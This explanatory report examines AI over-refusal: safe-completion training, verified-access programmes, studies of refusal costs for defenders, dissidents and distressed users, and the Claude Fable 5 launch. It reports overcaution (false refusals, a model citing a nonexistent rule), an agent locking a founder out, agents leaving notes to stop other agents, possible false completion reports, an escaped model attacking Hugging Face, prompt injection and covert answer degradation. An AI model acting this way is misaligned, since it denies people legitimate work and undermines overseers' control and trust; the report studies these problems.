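All the remedies so far try to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones. That is often impossible, because an honest person and a criminal can ask for the same thing in the same words. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's alternative of training the model to judge whether its answer would be safe.

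For example, OpenAI's older model, o3, fully answered one version of a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. It flatly refused another version that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the same information would answer both. The model had learned to help completely or not at all, depending on the user's apparent intent.

GPT-5, the first model with the new training, has three options. It can answer fully, give general information without the dangerous details, or refuse and suggest something safer. During training, each answer receives a reward:

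reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. But if the user states a harmful aim, OpenAI's policy requires a refusal even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

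A third option, such as giving an overview, can reduce the harm from both refusing honest users and helping malicious ones, even if the model gets no better at guessing intent. Suppose refusing an honest user does 1 unit of harm and fully helping a malicious one does 20. An overview does 0.3 units of harm if the user is honest, because they wanted more, and 2 units if the user is malicious. If the model can only refuse or help fully, it should refuse when the chance of malice is above about 5%. If it can also give an overview, it should help fully below about 1.6%, give an overview between about 1.6% and 26%, and refuse above that.

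The new option therefore gives an overview to honest users whom the model would have refused, but also to some who would have received a full answer. The second outcome occurred in the fireworks example, where GPT-5 withheld the figures that o3 had supplied and offered a checklist instead. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter public account, acknowledges that the training makes models more conservative about risky content even when they comply.

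Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise similar models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 real requests about illegal or dangerous activities. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

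AI judges also rated the safe-completion model more helpful on a larger set of about 9,000 requests. But the largest gain, more than one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious requests, where the model gave safety advice or alternatives instead of a bare refusal. The gain on harmless requests was small, so the method does more to improve refusals than to prevent false ones. The judges scored helpfulness only for answers they considered safe, so the two models' averages don't cover exactly the same requests.

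Harmful compliance did not fall everywhere. In this controlled comparison, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activities, though Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious. They also found that 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biology questions could do moderate or severe harm, compared with 43% of o3's. GPT-5 is a more capable model, however, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

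*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more limited approach, which leaves the decision to refuse unchanged but adds an explanation and alternatives to make the refusal more useful. This shouldn't reduce the number of false refusals, but each one would do less harm. Under the threshold rule, the reduced harm would even justify refusing slightly more often.

### Verified access for professionals

The text of a request may not show whether a security engineer or a criminal wrote it. Companies can check who the user is and give approved professionals a looser filter. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that the risk depends on the user and their level of access as well as on the model.

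Verifying users can help a company tell professionals from attackers because it adds evidence that the request itself doesn't contain. If a check admits 90% of genuine professionals and 5% of attackers, it cuts the odds that an approved applicant is an attacker by a factor of 18. The company can then loosen its filter for approved users only. OpenAI, for example, blocks fewer requests from approved security workers who analyse malware or test repairs, but still blocks credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

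In October 2026, Anthropic aimed to give applicants to its *Cyber Verification Program* a decision, or ask them for more information, within seven business days, up from an earlier target of two. Access to one of the programme's models, Claude Mythos 5.1, takes about five business days longer for customers who use it through other cloud companies. Anyone can still use the ordinary models to find flaws in their own code, but the filters may interrupt malware analysis.

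The checks also exclude people. Anthropic offers individuals only the lowest of three access levels and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant for the highest level.

OpenAI requires individuals in its Daybreak programme to have a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key. It rejects anyone under 18 and doesn't operate the programme in every region. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once removed some approved users because of its own technical error, then told them to apply again with no guarantee of getting back in. Approved users can still have legitimate requests blocked.

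Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must show that the research fits their mission, have controls against misuse by their own staff, and usually agree to cover certain losses if someone misuses the access. In August 2026, Anthropic had just enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, and its Fable models still blocked professional biology work. After an update to the biology filter that month, Anthropic still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to a weaker model.

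Verification can also make both kinds of error, because it can reject an honest researcher or approve a thief with a stolen account. The companies give no rates for either error in their descriptions of these programmes. Without those rates, it is impossible to calculate how much verification improves discrimination, or how much of the reduction in refusals comes from a higher threshold for approved users.

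### How far does this resemble human threat bias?

People, other animals and models all generalise from surface cues that accompanied danger in the past. An animal runs when it hears rustling because a lion can make that sound, and a model refuses a question about a filing cabinet because its training paired filing cabinets with theft.

Animals and AI models lean towards false alarms for different reasons. Under the smoke detector principle, animals flee too often because missing a real threat can kill them. A model leans towards refusal because of the examples its developers chose and the weight they gave each kind of error, not because a harmful answer would hurt it. For example, when Xue and colleagues lowered α from 1 to 0.2 but kept the same harmful examples, refusals of harmless requests fell from 100% to 71%.

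Some over-refusal occurs because a model extends what it learned about harmful requests to harmless ones that resemble them. Nobody decided that filing cabinets were dangerous, and a model could have learned to refuse requests about them even if its developers had considered refusing a harmless request as bad as answering a harmful one. This is probably more like a learned phobia than a smoke alarm. A few sessions of exposure to the feared object usually relieve a phobia, and training on such harmless requests works in a similar way. But someone being treated for a fear of spiders can see that the spider does no harm, while a model depends on people or other models to label its examples correctly.

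Human threat bias can still enter a model through those labels and weights. If the people who choose them overestimate a danger, the model may learn to refuse too much even if training works as intended. Better contrastive learning or gradients can't correct this bias, because these methods only teach the model to follow its labels more accurately.

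## Who bears the cost when an AI system refuses?

A false refusal is only a nuisance to someone who wants a birthday poem, but it can do much more harm to a company under attack or to a person in distress who has nobody else to talk to. Some models also refuse biologists and people who mention certain minority groups more often than they refuse other users.

People often confuse refusal counts, complaints, measured losses and inferred harms. A refusal count shows how often a model declined, but not what happened to the person next. A complaint shows that somebody minded. A measured loss comes from comparing people whom a model refused with similar people whom it helped. An inferred harm is an argument that a refusal must have hurt someone, without a record of it happening. There are many counts of AI refusals and many complaints about them, but very few measured losses.

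### Cyber defenders

Computer security is an obvious place to look for damaging refusals, because someone removing malware from a server has to ask how it works, just as someone who wants to write malware does.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They found that AI models refused 12.2% of the prompts, although all came from an authorised exercise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for prompts about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack, and 34.3% for prompts about analysing malicious software. The models refused no prompts about reading system logs.

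Prompts with attack-related words such as "exploit" or "payload" got more refusals. So did prompts in which students said they had permission, for example by mentioning that they were on the defending team.

| Feature of the prompt | Refused with it | Refused without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related word | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| Claim of authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claim of authorisation, among prompts with an attack-related word | 50.0% | 28.7% |

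Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat claims of authorisation as suspect because attackers make them too. That would be reasonable, since anyone can type "I'm authorised", and the words are evidence of honesty only if honest people use them more often than attackers do. Companies therefore have a reason to check who a user is, as OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to do, rather than train models to accept what users write about themselves.

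The comparisons in the table are weaker than they look because they mostly compare different groups of prompts, and students may have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something risky. The 50.0% figure is especially uncertain because the published percentages imply that only about ten prompts contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorisation.

To deal with this, the researchers rewrote refused prompts without the claim of authorisation, and the refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, so some of those prompts would probably have been answered on a second try even with their original wording. A fair test would also have resubmitted them unchanged.

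Campbell and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a virus might well contain either phrase, so this method may also have inflated the refusal rates for malicious software and for prompts with attack-related words.

Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and marked 35% of them as refusals, while the search had marked 50%. They agreed with the search on 80% of the answers, so it had wrongly flagged 35 and missed 5 refusals. The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow for the overall rate. The search flagged a far smaller share of answers in the full set, so missed refusals matter more there. If 35% of the flagged answers were really helpful and 5% of the unflagged ones were really refusals, the corrected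 total would be about 294 refusals, almost the same as the 291 they reported. The overall rate may therefore be about right even though many individual labels are wrong.

All three models date from 2024, so none of these rates describes a current system. The researchers also did not show that refusals hurt the students. Their methods section describes a test of whether teams that met more refusals scored lower in the competition, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports a result. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a shorter account for Scale AI, where the researchers work, lists slower incident response among the consequences, but this harm is inferred. The same account describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, although the paper also counted vague or watered-down answers.

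### A refusal during a real attack

The best-documented case of a refusal hindering a defender comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems, stole passwords and moved between its servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the refusal hindered staff as they tried to work out what the intruder had done.

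The staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then used their own computers to run GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download.

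In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) reports that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test in which it ran without its usual safeguards. He also writes that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, but Hugging Face's own account gives no figure for lost time. Its staff say that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and they count it as a benefit that no stolen passwords left their own computers. The filters blocked legitimate work, but nobody has shown that the attack did more damage as a result.

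Bianco argues more broadly that Hugging Face was lucky. Its business is hosting downloadable models, so it had the skill to change models in the middle of an emergency, which most companies lack. When a model refuses, an analyst has to return to working by hand while the attacker carries on. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to have a substitute ready. His account is useful testimony from someone in the field, but it includes no refusal rates and no second case with a known delay. Hugging Face gives similar advice and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

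### Political speakers

The Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. The researchers asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) don't. The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions and for material that justified or joked about violence.

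| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or poem | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Material involving violence | 94% | 92% |

The gap appears only for critical material, so the models were not refusing more of everything to do with China or Saudi Arabia. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, so the law where the user was does not explain the refusals. An exile in Sydney who wanted to mock the king of Thailand would have met the same refusals.

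The Board doesn't know what caused the gap. Models may have picked up caution from their training data, developers may have restricted them deliberately, or several smaller choices may have combined. Laws alone are a less likely explanation because Taiwan, which has no enforced law against criticising its leaders, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above Turkey and another of the restrictive places. A model that treats anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive would produce that result regardless of Taiwan's laws.

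Writing a protest flyer can lead to prison in Saudi Arabia. Several models mentioned this risk, and it is an argument for some of these refusals. But the person asking usually knows the danger better than the model does, and a refusal takes the decision away from them. The models also refused limericks, though less often than flyers.

Some of the reasons the models gave for refusing were untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, saying that its rule applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". It then made all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked about only one leader could not have known that the rule didn't exist.

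The totals are fairly reliable, because people checked a separate sample of 390 answers and the automatic labels matched 97% of the time. The figures for individual models need more care, since those for Google's, DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models differ between the report's text and one of its tables, perhaps because someone swapped the labels. Like the competition study, this one counted refusals. The researchers didn't look for people who gave up on a flyer or a poem because a model wouldn't write it.

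### What do users think of refusals?

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested refusals on 599 Americans. Each person saw 18 general questions with answers the researchers had prepared. Some answers were true, some were false, and for most participants two or four were refusals. Participants rated their satisfaction with each answer from 1 to 5.

Raters liked true answers best, then false answers, and refusals least. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they partly recognized the errors, rating false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones on a five-point scale. A definite answer, true or false, scored almost two points higher than a refusal.

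Half of the people who received refusals also saw a short explanation that the system had found either too little information or conflicting information. The explanations helped only when refusals were rare.

| Refusals among the 18 answers | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

When a system sometimes admitted ignorance, people rated the answers it did give as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

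These refusals were for lack of knowledge, so they can't show how people react when a model refuses a request as dangerous. They do show why satisfaction is a poor measure of how much a refusal harms people. A false answer to a quiz question did the participants no harm, but someone who acts on a false answer about a medicine can be seriously harmed, and would have been better off with the refusal they disliked.

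Studies of safety refusals also find that people dislike them. In 2025, Stefan Pasch analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, with the rest being losses or ties. Refusing may not explain the whole difference, because models refuse different prompts from the ones they answer. Voters also saw a second answer alongside each refusal, which made the refusal look worse than it would have alone.

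In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants ambiguous requests, such as one for classic jokes, together with a motive. In one version the participant was a humorist collecting jokes for a book, and in the other they wanted jokes to offend people. The researchers then showed them a full answer or one of four kinds of refusal, ranging from a flat "I can't answer that" to "partial compliance", a vague answer that leaves out anything a person could act on.

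The motive of the person they were playing made almost no difference to people's ratings. They preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions, so the ratings measure how the refused person feels, not whether the refusal was right. Among the refusals, partial compliance did best, cutting negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

That result supports the general overviews that OpenAI now trains its models to give. However, Zheng and colleagues defined partial compliance as an answer that seems cooperative, with no mention that anything is being withheld, so some participants may have disliked it less because they didn't notice it was a refusal. A user who needed the missing detail would be no better off, and might not realise they should look elsewhere.

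### Do refused users give up?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users do after a refusal rather than how they rate it. He compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The comparison relies on the fact that chatbots respond with some randomness, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Whether a particular user gets a refusal is therefore partly luck, as it would be in an experiment.

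His data came from two public collections of real conversations and covered 15 models, several from 2023. He had enough data for a precise estimate for 13 combinations of a model and a collection. In seven of these, a refusal made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and smallest for GPT-4o. The other six showed no clear effect.

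This is the closest thing to a measured loss for ordinary users, but it only tracks whether they send another message. Users count as staying whether they are happy to continue or are trying to get around the refusal. Kireyev thinks such attempts explain why refused users of GPT-3.5 Turbo were instead estimated to be 8 points more likely to continue, although that estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a drop. Some users also leave because they have what they came for.

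The method also assumes that nearly identical prompts are equal in every way that matters. If users who word a prompt slightly more rudely are both more likely to be refused and more likely to leave anyway, the estimate will overstate the effect of refusal. Kireyev studied only prompts that an automatic filter had scored as at least slightly risky. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the 3 to 17 points are the effect of refusals in general, not just wrongful ones.

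Losing users is still a cost to a company, but the effects were weak or absent for about half the combinations, which suggests that the cost varies a good deal between products.

### People seeking mental-health support

A refusal can matter more to someone who has confided in a chatbot. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Thirteen of the 32 users said a chatbot had refused them.

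One man mentioned to a chatbot that alcohol affected him more as he got older. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this patronising, and it made him wonder what the company would do with what he had said. Another user asked about prayers and rituals that were important to her, and was told that the system couldn't break curses for her. Both refusals were false alarms triggered by ordinary conversations.

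Other refusals were harder to judge. One user became angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped talking and told him to get help, and he felt that he was losing a friend. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and later decided that ChatGPT had been right. The same advice was of little use to another user, who was afraid to ring a crisis line because the call might bring the police to her door. The harm a refusal does depends heavily on whether the person has anywhere else to go, and many people turn to a chatbot because they don't.

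The professionals mostly supported referring people in crisis to a human, because nobody can predict how a distressed person will take what a chatbot writes. They also saw a danger in doing so, and one warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), professionals rated example refusals 4.07 on average and users rated them 3.64. With so few participants, that difference could easily be due to chance. The examples also came mainly from news stories and online complaints, so they were worse than typical refusals. Interviews like these are useful for showing what a refusal rate leaves out, such as the tone of the message and the usefulness of the alternative it offers, but they can't show how often refusals harm people or whether they save any lives.

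The users disagreed about how a chatbot should refuse. One found blunt refusals shaming but came to prefer them to soft ones, because she at least knew what had happened. In a soft refusal, the chatbot changes the subject while seeming to carry on the conversation. Her view differs from the high ratings that Zheng and colleagues found for vague answers. Their participants each saw a given kind of refusal once, while she had seen hers many times and learned to recognise them.

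### Agents that stop halfway

In a chat, a refusal leaves the user where they started, but an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using other software, may already have changed something by the time it refuses. Suppose a company asks an agent to replace a database password. The agent sets the new password, then a filter blocks it before it can update the programs that use the database. Those programs stop working, and the company is worse off than if the agent had refused at the start.

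Long tasks, like long chat sessions, give a filter more chances to refuse wrongly. If each of 50 steps has an independent 0.5% chance of a false refusal, about 22% of tasks will have at least one. There may be nobody watching who could reword the refused request. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent defending a computer system might report that it had finished when it had skipped the steps it refused to do.

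*AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes worse cases, in which an agent or its safeguards go beyond declining and harm the user. An agent might lock people out of their own systems, or leave notes telling other agents not to finish the job.

A third example involves filters that switch to a weaker model when triggered. Attackers sometimes hide instructions for an agent in a web page or document, which is called prompt injection. If the hidden text mentions hacking, it may trigger the filter, and the weaker model that takes over is easier to fool. A filter meant to stop users from carrying out attacks would then leave the user more vulnerable to one.

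hadad accepts that agents have to refuse some things. The proposal is that they should stop, tell the user why, and leave any punishment to the company that runs them. One reason is that an outsider could otherwise turn the agent against its owner by planting a file that makes the owner look like a criminal. Another is that real criminals can run an agent in a sealed-off environment where it can't lock them out of anything, so the harm would fall mainly on honest users.

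This seems right about deliberate sabotage, but stopping can also do harm, as in the case of the half-changed password. An agent would do less damage if it checked the whole plan for likely refusals before starting and could undo its changes when it had to stop.

The discussion began with an incident in which, according to hadad, an AI system locked one of a company's founders out of the company's own AI system for more than 24 hours. His cofounder, simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that"*, blames safeguards against misuse. He thinks developers have trained models to resist every attempt to extract forbidden help, and that this has made the models irrationally suspicious of anything near a forbidden subject.

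The hypothesis is interesting but so far rests on one incident. Agents can also lock people out because they misunderstood an instruction or lost track of who is in charge. simeon_c proposes a good test, in which agents get tasks ranging from close to hacking to unrelated to it. If he is right, agents should act against their users more often as the tasks get closer to hacking. He already favours removing most cybersecurity safeguards from models, though he wants developers to run such experiments first. A change that large would need much more evidence than one incident, because it would also make the models more useful to attackers.

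### Italy's month without ChatGPT

None of this measures lost work. The earliest attempt to measure it used Italy's outright ban on ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Programmers in the rest of Europe could still use it, so economists could compare them with programmers in Italy.

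David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked the work that more than 8,000 programmers posted on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They reported in 2023 that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Searches for ways to get around internet blocks rose, as did the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Output apparently recovered because programmers found another way to reach ChatGPT.

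Later evidence has weakened the 50% figure. In 2024 the same two economists published a larger analysis of more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. The size and even the direction of the effect depended on whom the researchers studied and how they measured output.

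Another group, led by Jeremy Bertomeu, found that during the ban, shares in Italian companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed ones. That is a very large effect for a one-month block on a chatbot, especially since most of its users could get round it. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, so the figure reflects expectations more than lost output.

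A ban also differs from a refusal because it takes away every answer at once. In spring 2023 few people had built their work around ChatGPT, so a similar ban today would probably do more damage. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for modern models or for refusals. A company that plans to loosen a filter could produce one fairly easily by loosening it for a random half of its approved security or biology customers and comparing how much work each half finishes.

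### Where do refused users go?

Many of these people found an alternative. Hugging Face moved to a model without the filter, many Italians bypassed the block, and one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's decision to use a Chinese model drew even more attention than the attack. These cases show that users find alternatives, but not how often. Kireyev's data don't show the frequency either, because they end when the user leaves.

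The effect of a refusal depends on whether the user can get the same help elsewhere. An honest user who can find it in a minute loses only a minute to a false refusal, but refusing a criminal who can do the same prevents nothing. The imaginary filter from the start of this report made 101 false blocks for each harmful request it stopped. If 60% of the people behind those harmful requests then got equally good help from another model, the filter would make about 250 false blocks for each person it kept from getting harmful help.

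Bianco believes that attackers have mostly switched already to downloadable models with few restrictions, and he points out that the best of these are nearly as good as the restricted ones. But simeon_c writes that skilled attackers have been getting past the safeguards on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to use it. They would have little reason to do this if free models worked just as well for them. That suggests the restricted models still offer attackers something extra, and that refusing attackers still does some good.

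The balance probably differs by subject. Almost any model can write a rude joke or a protest flyer, so refusing protects hardly anyone and does little more than irritate honest users and waste their time. Good substitutes are scarcer for the most advanced hacking or biology, so a refusal is more likely to stop a criminal, but also more likely to leave an honest specialist without help.

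## What happened when a leading AI model was released with deliberately broad filters?

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model unusually good at advanced biology and hacking, and set its filters to block many requests that the company thought were probably harmless. Outsiders began measuring the false alarms the same day. Three days later, the US government acted on a report that somebody had got past the filters.

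### The release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that protect important software, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 9 June, the company released a successor in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to the same group, with its cybersecurity filters lifted. Claude Fable 5, the same model with stricter filters, was available to anyone.

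The filters are safety classifiers that screen for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request falls back to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app tells the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who connect their own software to the model get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, a flagged request fails and the developer receives a reason for the refusal.

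Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Its launch post gave two reasons for broadening the filters: well-funded groups might want help with dangerous research, and its models had become much better at real scientific work. For example, they could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models could. This is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic judged that the unfiltered model could probably help expert teams develop new biological weapons faster, although the model fell short of the company's formal threshold for replacing a world-class specialist. Anthropic therefore sent almost all biology questions to Opus 4.8.

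The cybersecurity filter was more selective. Anthropic published a list that sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a water supply | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until the company can check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
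| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, responding to an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Most of the blocked requests in the third group fall in the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier is set to block so that fewer dangerous ones pass. Anthropic lowered the blocking threshold for Fable 5, which made this margin much wider than for any earlier model.

A margin also helps against attackers who keep changing their requests, which the threshold rule doesn't account for because it treats each request as fixed. Anthropic argues that most ways of getting past a filter are narrow and take the attacker only slightly beyond its boundary. If the requests just beyond that boundary are harmless, the attacker gains very little.

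Anthropic used such broad filters mainly to release the model sooner. It had doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch, but precise filters take time to build. The company later wrote that waiting for better biology filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. On launch day, Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, told Fortune (2026) that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first.

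### Complaints and measurements

Users soon found that the filter blocked harmless requests. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) describes a bug report about the filter blocking a session whose only input was "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a CV for a security architect job. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that basic questions about cancer went to the weaker model, and quotes a company spokesperson who called the safeguards "overly conservative". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, thought they were "a little too trigger-happy".

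These complaints show what kinds of mistakes the filters made, but not how often they made them. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar et al., 2026) measured the rate for health questions. Between 9 and 12 June, the researchers typed 500 questions from a public collection of health searches into Fable 5. The filter sent 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus 4.8 and cut off another 21 answers partway through. Fable 5 fully answered the other 236.

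The filter rerouted 32 of 36 questions about cancer but five of 19 about mental health. It rerouted 21 of the 22 questions containing the word "survive" and one of 55 about diagnosis or treatment. It let through a question about whether high blood pressure causes blue lips but rerouted the same question about low blood pressure. Adiniaev and colleagues point out that the words people use to ask about a disease overlap with the words that trigger the filter. They didn't record Opus 4.8's answers, so the study shows how often the filter would have rerouted patients' questions, but not whether patients got worse advice. An answer that stops in the middle is probably more dangerous for a patient than a change of model, because the missing part may contain the warning.

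The effect on medical exam questions was also large. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared Fable 5 with two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, which refused almost none of the text questions.

| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5's score, refusals counted as errors | Fable 5's score on questions it answered | Best score of the other models |
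|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exam questions) | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable, because the other models' scores cover all the questions and Fable 5's cover only the ones it answered. But the refused questions don't seem to have been especially hard. The other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Over 90% of its MedQA refusals were on the basic science part of the exam, which resembles laboratory biology more than patient care does.

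On a fourth test, RareBench, the model had to suggest diagnoses from a list of symptoms, and the filter blocked 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues then retried the blocked cases with a more neutrally worded request, but 1,011 still failed. They report refusal rates by source ranging from 99.7% in a collection of mostly inherited metabolic disorders to 48.8% in one where the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases. They say these rates are for the original wording, but the rates imply 1,011 refusals in total, so they must describe the second attempt. With the original wording, the filter hardly distinguished between diseases.

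Okonkwo and colleagues also found no sign of a fallback to Opus 4.8 in any of the 1,945 refusals they recorded, and present this as a conflict with Anthropic's documentation. But they used the developer API, where, according to the system card, a fallback happens only if the developer turns it on. A hospital that had built Fable 5 into its own software might therefore have got no answer where a patient using the app would have got one.

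An unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a rough idea of what the filter blocked. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of 15 virology questions. It blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics or the 15 on computer security. With so few questions, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance, but we would expect both rates from a filter set to catch biology in general rather than dangerous biology.

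Companies that test AI models had trouble deciding what they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5, it fell back to another model on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. With Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions, the score was 93.18%, the second-highest of any model. With refusals counted as failures, it was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. Opus 4.8 supplied about 38 percentage points of correct answers, so people with a fallback lost much less than the refusal rates suggest. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

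Security workers appear less often in these measurements, but Fable was reportedly among the models that blocked Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse the July attack. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so by its own definition those blocks were mistakes.

### What share of use did the filters affect?

Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions comes from early data and covers fallbacks on any subject. Some secondary reports also cite 0.05% of queries, but that figure isn't in the launch post and matches the one for the earlier, narrower filter on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

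The 5% figure is compatible with Adiniaev and colleagues' 48.6%. If about half of health questions of this kind cause a fallback and fewer than 5% of sessions contain a fallback, such questions can come up in at most about one session in ten. That is plausible for a model that many people use for programming.

### Hidden limits on help with AI development

A separate safeguard, which affected 0.03% of traffic, caused the angriest complaints. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would help other companies build powerful AI without adequate safety measures. When the system detected work on the most advanced language models, such as designing chips or the infrastructure for training them, it made Fable 5's answers less useful without telling the user. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original system card, which estimated that most of the affected traffic came from fewer than 0.1%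 of organisations.

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that the backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, feared the policy would hold back people who develop AI for cancer research. Anthropic said that most AI research would be unaffected, but users had no way to check whether the policy had affected theirs.

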